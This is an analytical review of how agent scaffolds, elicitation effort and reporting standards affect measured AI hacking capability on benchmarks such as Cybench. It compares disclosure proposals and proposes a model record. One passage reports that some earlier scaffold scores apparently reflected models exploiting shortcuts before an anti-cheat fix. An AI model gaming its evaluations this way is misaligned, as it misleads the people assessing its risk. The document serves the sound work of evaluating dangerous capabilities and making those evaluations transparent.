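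The two studies are probably both right about the scaffolds they tested. Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately bare scaffold with a well-equipped one, while Liu and Han compared three widely used products. Replacing a bare scaffold with a competent one may bring a large gain, and later refinements may add much less. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A study of a new offensive agent could therefore show a large scaffold effect mainly because its baseline was poor.

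Disclosure has practical value even if scaffold variance doesn't exceed model variance. If two papers report models 5 points apart, a pairing effect like OpenCode's with Qwen3.8-27B is large enough to reverse the order, and readers who don't know the scaffolds can't rule one out. Still, calling every such comparison "invalid" is too strong. If all the models ran in the same undisclosed scaffold, the ranking would be correct for that scaffold, although outsiders couldn't reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure standard to address both problems.

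### One model in five scaffolds on Cybench

All these studies concern coding, medicine or general tasks. In hacking, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Most of them work at the security company Alias Robotics, and alias2-mini is the company's own model.

| Scaffold | Solved (of 33) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
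| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |

The range from 7 to 15 is 24 percentage points, far wider than most of the gaps Liu and Han found. But the study can't show whether scaffolds matter more than models in hacking, because it tested only one model. The team also chose a mid-strength model because a stronger one would solve the easier challenges in any scaffold, leaving less room for differences. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 94% of Cybench tasks in Kassianik and colleagues' simple scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added at most 6 points.

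The scaffolds also had unequal budgets. All had the same time limit per challenge, but only CAI had a hard limit of $10 and 100 turns per run. Claude Code used more than six times as many tokens as CAI. According to the paper's appendix, 11 of CAI's attempts ended at a cost between $9.41 and $9.87, and all 11 failed. Claude Code and Codex each solved three of those challenges, so the spending limit might explain three challenges of CAI's eight-challenge deficit.

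The cost records are inconsistent. With a $10 limit per run, 33 runs should cost no more than $330, but the main results list a total of $727 for CAI and the appendix lists $118.

Each scaffold attempted each challenge only once. Claude Code solved nine challenges that CAI failed, and CAI solved one that Claude Code failed, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 in a paired test. That would be fairly good evidence if the team had planned only this comparison, but five scaffolds allow ten pairwise comparisons. Claude Code solved five challenges that GCAI failed, and GCAI solved none that Claude Code failed, which gives a p-value of 0.06.

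The paper also contains a conflicting set of results. An appendix table credits Codex with 20 challenges, CAI with 19, Claude Code with 18 and GCAI with 17, which makes CAI the second-best scaffold, whereas it is the worst in the main results. The appendix figures may come from an earlier round, since the caption of the table behind the main results mentions a "post-fix anti-cheat" campaign. If so, blocking shortcuts changed the ranking, and the earlier scores partly measured how easily each scaffold let the model cheat.

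GCAI may have had an advantage too. Its automatic search used Cybench challenges, and the paper doesn't say whether the team kept these separate from the 33 in the comparison. Any overlap would probably have inflated GCAI's score.

Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the result because it makes the model as well as CAI, GCAI and CSI, the system that runs several scaffolds together. The company reported that CAI came last, but the paper also concludes that combining scaffolds works best, which is an argument for CSI.

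The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI together solved 17 of the 33 challenges, compared with 15 for the best one alone. But using four scaffolds also means four attempts at each challenge. In an earlier test with different limits, the same model solved 16 with three attempts at each, so most of the benefit of combining scaffolds might come from the extra attempts. When the four scaffolds could share notes, they solved 19, but the team ran this version only once as well.

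*ReCreate* (2026) found a bigger gain with GPT-4o on 300 software bugs, where the best of five scaffolds solved 147 and all five together solved 184. A team would have to give the best scaffold five attempts as well to tell how much of the gain came from using different scaffolds and how much from making more attempts.

### Locked-scaffold and factorial comparisons

Researchers can compare models by running every model in the same scaffold (a locked-scaffold comparison) or every model in every scaffold (a factorial comparison). Zhang and colleagues accept either if researchers disclose the scaffolds. The table gives the number of attempts for four models, 40 tasks and three runs per task, and uses the cost of about $10 per attempt that AISI reported for long hacking runs.

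| | Locked scaffold | Factorial, with three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | How the models compare in that scaffold | Model variance, scaffold variance and their interaction within the grid |
| What it leaves open | Whether the ranking holds in other scaffolds | Results for models and scaffolds outside the grid |
| Attempts | 480 | 1,440 |
| Cost | $4,800 | $14,400 |

Zhang and colleagues' grid of nine combinations cost $216, while Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 to run 16 combinations on 54 benchmarks.

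In a locked comparison, a scaffold that adds 10 points to every model's score doesn't change the differences between models. The comparison can mislead only if the scaffold helps some models more than others, and results from a single scaffold can't show whether it does.

Happe and Cito used Cochise for a similar comparison. On the same practice network, Claude Opus 4.7 took over accounts more than twice as fast as Gemini 3 Flash. But each model took full control of the network in three of its five runs, and Gemini 3 Flash cost about a twelfth as much per hour. Even with the scaffold locked, which model is better depends on whether the measure is speed, success or cost.

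Testing every model in the same scaffold can favour models whose behaviour suits it. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on long optimisation tasks using the Terminus-2 scaffold. GPT-5.4 finished in the lower half, mainly because it tended to stop early. The study then ran four models in two more scaffolds on 25 of the tasks. In the lightweight scaffold pi-mono, GPT-5.4 came first with a score of 0.50, while the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.27. In mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64, compared with 0.21 in pi-mono.

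Part of that increase came from elicitation. Models had been submitting too early in mini-SWE-agent, so the team rewrote the scaffold's prompt to tell them to keep improving their solutions. Kimi K2.6 also spent about five times as much per attempt in mini-SWE-agent as in pi-mono. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of scaffold, prompt and spending.

A shared scaffold can also understate the abilities of the strongest models. On 82 hard tasks, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.2 by 9.7 points when both ran in Terminus-2. The lead grew to 19.5 points when GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, its developer's own scaffold, and GLM 5.2 ran in Claude Code. Terminus-2 has no built-in web or image tools, which may explain part of the difference. These scores come from one attempt per task, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

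Training can make a model depend even more on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Using Claude Code as the fixed scaffold could therefore favour a model trained in it. A neutral scaffold avoids this bias but may remove some of the ability that users and attackers would get in practice.

Factorial comparisons can reveal such problems, but researchers can't always test every combination of model and scaffold. Happe and Cito note that the current version of PentestGPT depends on Claude Code and can't run models from other developers. Crossed designs also seem to be uncommon in hacking research. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), a paper on an agent for CTF challenges, says that the decisive next experiment would cross two or more tool interfaces with two models on a fixed set of challenges. *SWE-Test*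 (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, takes an intermediate approach, with a fixed scaffold for its main controlled comparisons and Terminus-2 for an ablation.

A team with a limited budget could run every model in one scaffold, then run the top few in a second one and repeat some runs unchanged. If two models keep their order in both scaffolds and the gap between them is larger than the difference between reruns, the ranking is fairly reliable. If the order changes, the team should report both results instead of choosing one.

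### Capability apart from any scaffold

Some researchers doubt that a model has any level of capability apart from a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, treats performance as a property of the model and scaffold together. Even the simplest test needs some scaffold, and the scaffold's design can change the score. On this view, the question "how good is model A at hacking?" is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

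Even if this view is correct, a team can still report what a model achieves in a named scaffold and how two models compare there. It is reasonable to call one model more capable if it wins in every scaffold that anyone has tried, but neither model does in the example grid. A team can also report the best score it found, which would be 60 for model A and 55 for model B, along with the elicitation effort it spent. The best score is more useful for judging danger than an average over scaffolds, although it is only a lower bound, since someone else might build a better scaffold.

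Some evidence also suggests that part of a model's ability carries over between scaffolds. Liu and Han compared the sets of files an agent edited in two attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Two runs in the same scaffold scored 0.80, two runs in different scaffolds 0.79, and runs with different models 0.74. Wang and colleagues found that on two kinds of medical task, scaffolds mostly differed in how often the agent gave an answer. On questions answered in every scaffold, the scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. Those questions may have been easier than average, but the result suggests that scaffolds often have more effect on whether a model delivers its answer than on whether the answer is right.

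This is less clear for long attacks. Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent on their practice network. It kept up with much larger products in Liu and Han's coding tests, but here it managed some initial exploitation without progressing to a multistage attack, perhaps because it has no system for managing a long history. Happe and Cito caution that this was one pairing at one point in time, and they expect tasks to require less scaffolding as models improve.

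## Proposed disclosure formats, current practice and objections

Readers can interpret a model's score only if the team publishes enough about both the model and its scaffold, whether or not the model has a level of ability apart from that scaffold. Researchers have proposed several formats for this, but none was designed specifically for hacking tests, and none requires teams to report engineer-hours.

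### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI companies should publish when they report tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, with a minimum and a fuller level for each. It grades only the reporting, so a company could get full credit for an honest account of a poor test. Five criteria deal most directly with elicitation.

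| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the company tested, and whether any was the released one | If it tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, for example in time spent, or why they didn't try |
| Elicitation | A list of methods, covering prompts, sampling, tools and any scaffold | Much more detail, including how the team designed its prompts, examples if possible, token or time limits, and settings such as temperature |
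| Uncertainty | An error margin | The number of runs |
| Ablations | Results under major variations of the test, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for each variation, or a reason for having none |

For agents, the minimum also includes a description of the scaffold or of how the team developed it.

These rules are looser than a reader of hacking studies would want. Reporting token limits is required only for full credit, although the limits can change an agent's score a great deal. Any major variation that bears on safety meets the ablation criterion, so a team could satisfy it by running its agent with and without safeguards, even if it never removed any part of the scaffold.

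Staff time appears mainly in the sample texts that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show good reporting. In one, six full-time researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, outside specialists add 120 hours and domain experts add 40. The total is about 2,080 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. The imaginary team also reads transcripts for spurious failures and repeatedly changes its prompts and tools, but McCaslin and colleagues don't give the number of iterations. A real company could leave out both the hours and the number of iterations and still get full credit for its elicitation methods.

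McCaslin and colleagues expect extending STREAM to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward, but nobody seems to have published a cybersecurity version as of December 2026. Such a version could keep most of the criteria, but it should probably move token limits into the minimum requirements and add a criterion for reporting at least one result from a second scaffold.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues propose a seven-section form, called a Harness Card, for disclosing scaffolds. The last column of the table below gives a feature of a hacking study that would belong in each section.

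| Section | Some of the required details | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Network access, time limits, step limits | Cybench's 15 steps |
| Tool | List of tools, format of error messages | Naptime's debugger |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, memory | Cybench's memory of three exchanges |
| Scheduling | Control loop, stopping rule, retries | The UK AI Security Institute's automatic "please proceed" messages |
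| Observability | Logs, and whether anyone can audit failures afterwards | Cochise's labels for the component behind each model call |
| Verification | How the scaffold reads and checks the model's output | Structured output on InterCode-CTF |
| Governance | Permissions, and points where a person must approve an action | The control panel in *CTFusion* that lets staff step in |

Zhang and colleagues' card for the fullest of their three scaffolds has seven lines, with entries such as a 32,000-token context limit and three attempts at each failed tool call. Their complete specification has 25 rows, a level of detail they consider necessary to reproduce the experiment. Seven-line cards would show where two scaffolds differ but wouldn't contain enough detail to rebuild either one.

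The card has no field for the prompt text, so a team could complete all seven sections without publishing any of its instructions. The card also describes only the finished scaffold and doesn't record how many versions the team tried.

Zhang and colleagues want teams to support the card with experiments. At minimum, teams would run two models in two meaningfully different scaffolds, with the same tasks, limits and grading. They also propose measures that teams could calculate from their logs, such as how often an agent recovers from an error within a given number of steps. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet calculated these measures for their own runs, so it is unclear how informative they would be.

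### Evaluation Cards

Evaluators have to fill in STREAM and the Harness Card themselves. *Evaluation Cards* describes software that instead assembles a record from public sources, because few people adopted earlier forms that had to be filled in by hand. The record's 28 fields draw on a review of 52 papers.

The software checks four things about each result: whether it includes the settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same test are comparable. For an agent, these settings are the temperature, maximum output length, scaffold, evaluation plan and limits on the run. The software shows readers which fields are missing but gives no overall grade.

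The fields cover only what evaluators are likely to publish. The team deliberately left out decisions made during the process, such as pilot runs and commitments before the test, and expects preregistration or similar systems to record them. Software also can't collect figures for engineer-hours and tuning iterations that nobody has released.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to making disclosure compulsory. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), whose safety and security chapter applies to the models that pose the greatest risks. Signatories commit to reproducible evaluations with internal and external validity. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what the relevant attackers could realistically do with prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning.

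Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model. But the chapter does not require a log of iterations or a count of staff hours, and the public may see only a summary of what the AI Office receives.

### What evaluators publish

Even detailed company reports have fallen well short of STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time and came out before STREAM.

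Two analysts judged most of the evaluations independently. All three researchers then discussed their disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. (They had all helped to write STREAM, so they were well qualified to apply it but had some stake in showing a need for it.)

Of the 23 criteria in their count, 16 were each partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included the one on elicitation methods. This implies that none of the three companies published even the minimum list of methods for any of these tests.

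One of their cases shows how a testing choice can hide progress. On a virology test, OpenAI had its models pick one correct option per question, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later asked the same models to find all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format in its report, but few readers would have guessed that it might make the test too easy to reveal a difference between the two models. A tight token limit could hide a similar difference between two hacking agents.

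*Evaluation Cards* collects about 102,000 results for 635 benchmarks. Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lack at least one setting needed for a rerun. None of the records for agent tests includes an evaluation plan or limits on the run. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported 0.0%.

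These percentages measure what the database records, and they probably understate how much the underlying evaluations disclose. For example, a company may give its token limit in a PDF that the software never reads. Figures of exactly 100% missing and 0.0% present suggest that some sources feeding the database don't collect those fields. Even so, someone comparing agents through these sources would find almost none of the information they need.

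### Two cyber evaluations from 2026

Recent evaluations of hacking ability leave out much of the same information. The first column below covers the cyber section of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The second covers a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

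| Record | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Public version of the company's own scaffold, Mirror, not tuned for hacking | Not stated |
| Engineer-hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tuning iterations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prompts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Component ablations | None reported | None reported |
| Budget | 1,000 commands per challenge; token limit not stated | 100 million tokens per attempt at a network attack; not stated for exploit tasks |
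| Safeguards | Model trained to refuse some cyber requests; number of refusals not stated | Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting the tasks; testers had those of closed US models switched off |

Reflection AI is unusually frank about the scaffold. It says that the score depends as much on the scaffold as on the model, and that a stronger scaffold would likely raise it. The company still rates Beam's cyber risk as limited, partly because success falls so steeply from medium to hard challenges that better scaffolding would not change the overall assessment.

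The results by difficulty give some reason to doubt this. Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, while most models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of them. Yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. METR treats failures on easy tasks as a warning sign of poor elicitation, and Beam's results fit that pattern. Refusal training could also be responsible, since a model may refuse an easy challenge that it is able to solve. Chance could be too, since there were only 14 challenges at each of these levels. A count of refusals and a few transcripts of the five easy failures would do much to show which explanation is right. The answer matters more for an open-weight model, because attackers can build their own scaffold and train away refusals.

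Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two government bodies published their assessment on 23 July. Unless they had earlier access, they spent at most a week on elicitation specific to this model. In their tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Unequal elicitation seems unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, but readers can't estimate how much it does explain. The testers may have described their scaffolds elsewhere, since they refer readers to earlier reports for the method behind their combined capability score.

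Academic studies from 2026, such as those by Milner and colleagues and by Happe and Cito, often disclose more about the test, including the scaffold and its costs or spending limits. They mostly describe the reported runs and give much less detail about the work done before those runs.

Missing records of elicitation effort matter more when an agent fails than when it succeeds. AISI acknowledges that its time-horizon tests understate what models can do because they use a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It keeps the cap because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate time horizons, and because the cap makes models comparable. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two named models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three models had their cyber safeguards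 disabled. The successes show that the two Astra models can do this without human help in at least one scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked the ability, or it may have needed a different scaffold or more tuning. A reader would need to know how much effort went into eliciting that model to judge which is more likely.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Published scaffolds and prompts may help attackers. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* gives this worry some support, because an attacker who had its method could repeat it cheaply.

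The AAIMES Network's blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company withhold sensitive details if it showed them to an independent party and published that party's statement.

Most records of elicitation effort would be safe to publish. An attacker gains very little from learning that a team spent 110 hours and tried 24 versions. Ablation results are somewhat more useful to an attacker because they show which tools are worth building, but a team can write "a debugger" without naming the product or releasing its code. A published hash of a secret prompt would help an auditor, but the public could not learn from it how much hacking knowledge the prompt contained. There is little evidence yet on whether outside statements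 give readers enough confidence to make up for missing details.

Companies may also want to keep their scaffolds secret for commercial reasons. Zhang and colleagues note that vendors have strong incentives to compete on this layer of software. A company could protect its code through private review and still publish its hours, budgets and ablation scores.

Current practice suggests that secrecy explains only some of the omissions. Reed and colleagues found that each of the three companies published useful details that the others left out, so at least some of those details could be released despite competition. Reflection AI avoided the secrecy problem by testing Beam in a scaffold that is already public. If the company has a better one in-house, however, the published score would understate what its own staff could achieve. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave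 a full account of elicitation, and secrecy remains a plausible reason for that omission.

Small teams also object that some of these records are expensive to produce. Zhang and colleagues' grid cost about 12 cents for each of its 1,800 attempts. At the $10 per attempt that AISI reported for long hacking runs, the same grid would cost $18,000. Even the smallest grid Zhang and colleagues accept, with 40 tasks and one attempt at each, would cost $1,600.

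Tiers of detail would help teams with small budgets. STREAM has two levels, *Evaluation Cards* accepts partly completed records, and the AAIMES Network thinks expectations should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. Writing down a token limit or a scaffold version takes almost no time, so a small budget is a good reason to skip a factorial comparison but not to omit the settings. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time the full forms take.

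Engineer-hours are easy to misreport, and requiring teams to publish them might only produce convenient numbers. Reviewers could check the hours against the dates of code changes, run logs or public dates, as in the case of Kimi K3, but no study has tested how well such checks catch deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure also doesn't stop a team from choosing a scaffold that suits the result it wants. A complete record of the scaffolds the team tried would reveal this, but a dishonest team would leave some out.

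Finally, people may fill in long checklists carelessly. Reviewers couldn't confirm some NeurIPS checklist answers, which gives this objection some support. The AAIMES Network also warns that overly rigid reporting formats can encourage gaming.

The most promising reply is to have software fill in whatever it can. A scaffold already handles the token limit, model version, prompt text and number of attempts, so it could write them to a file after every run. *Evaluation Cards* shows that automatic collection works on a large scale, but its many empty fields show that software can't collect what evaluators don't publish. People would still have to enter the hours and explain why they made each change, so it makes sense to keep that part of the form short.

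### A model record

The study, Model X and the numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. The last column gives the source of each field, and "new" marks fields that neither the proposals above nor the evaluation organizations' guidelines require.

| Field | Entry | Origin of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate what a small criminal group could do with Model X | STREAM |
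| Model | Model X, version of 3 August 2026 | STREAM |
| Safeguards | Off, by agreement with the developer; 4 refusals in 240 attempts, counted as failures | STREAM |
| Scaffold | A named public scaffold at a fixed version, plus 900 lines of new code; command line, Python and a debugger; memory of the last 20 exchanges | Harness Card |
| Human help during runs | None | Harness Card, in part |
| Tasks | 60 for tuning; 80 for testing, from competitions the team had not seen | International Network; the team's prior knowledge is new |
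| Budget | 5 million tokens per attempt, 3 attempts per task, $2 per attempt on average | STREAM and *Evaluation Cards* |
| Score | 53% of attempts (127 of 240); the three complete runs scored 51%, 53% and 55% | STREAM |
| Prompt | Version 14; hash published, text held by a reviewer; two sentences give methods for cryptography, the rest cover conduct and tools | International Network; the hash and the sorting by content are new |
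| Tuning iterations | 24, of which 9 raised the tuning score; full log published | International Network |
| Engineer-hours | 110 on the agent (60 building, 50 reading transcripts) and 30 on repairs to the test; two engineers, one a former CTF player | New |
| Machine time for tuning | $2,900 | New |
| Effort curve | Test scores after 0, 10, 50 and 110 hours: 31%, 44%, 51% and 53% | New |
| Component ablations | 45% without the debugger, 48% without the cryptography methods; same token limit | STREAM accepts any major variation; the equal budget is new |
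| Second model | Model Y: 24% in the original public scaffold, 39% in the final one; tuning used only Model X | Zhang and colleagues |
| Outside check | A reviewer read the prompt and compared the hours with the dates of code changes | STREAM; the check on hours is new |
| Interests | No financial tie to either model's developer | AAIMES Network |

At $2 per attempt, the team would pay $480 to test the final agent and another $3,360 for the effort curve, the ablations and the second model. A small team could skip those three rows and say so. It could fill in most of the other rows, including the engineer-hours, from notes and logs kept during the work.
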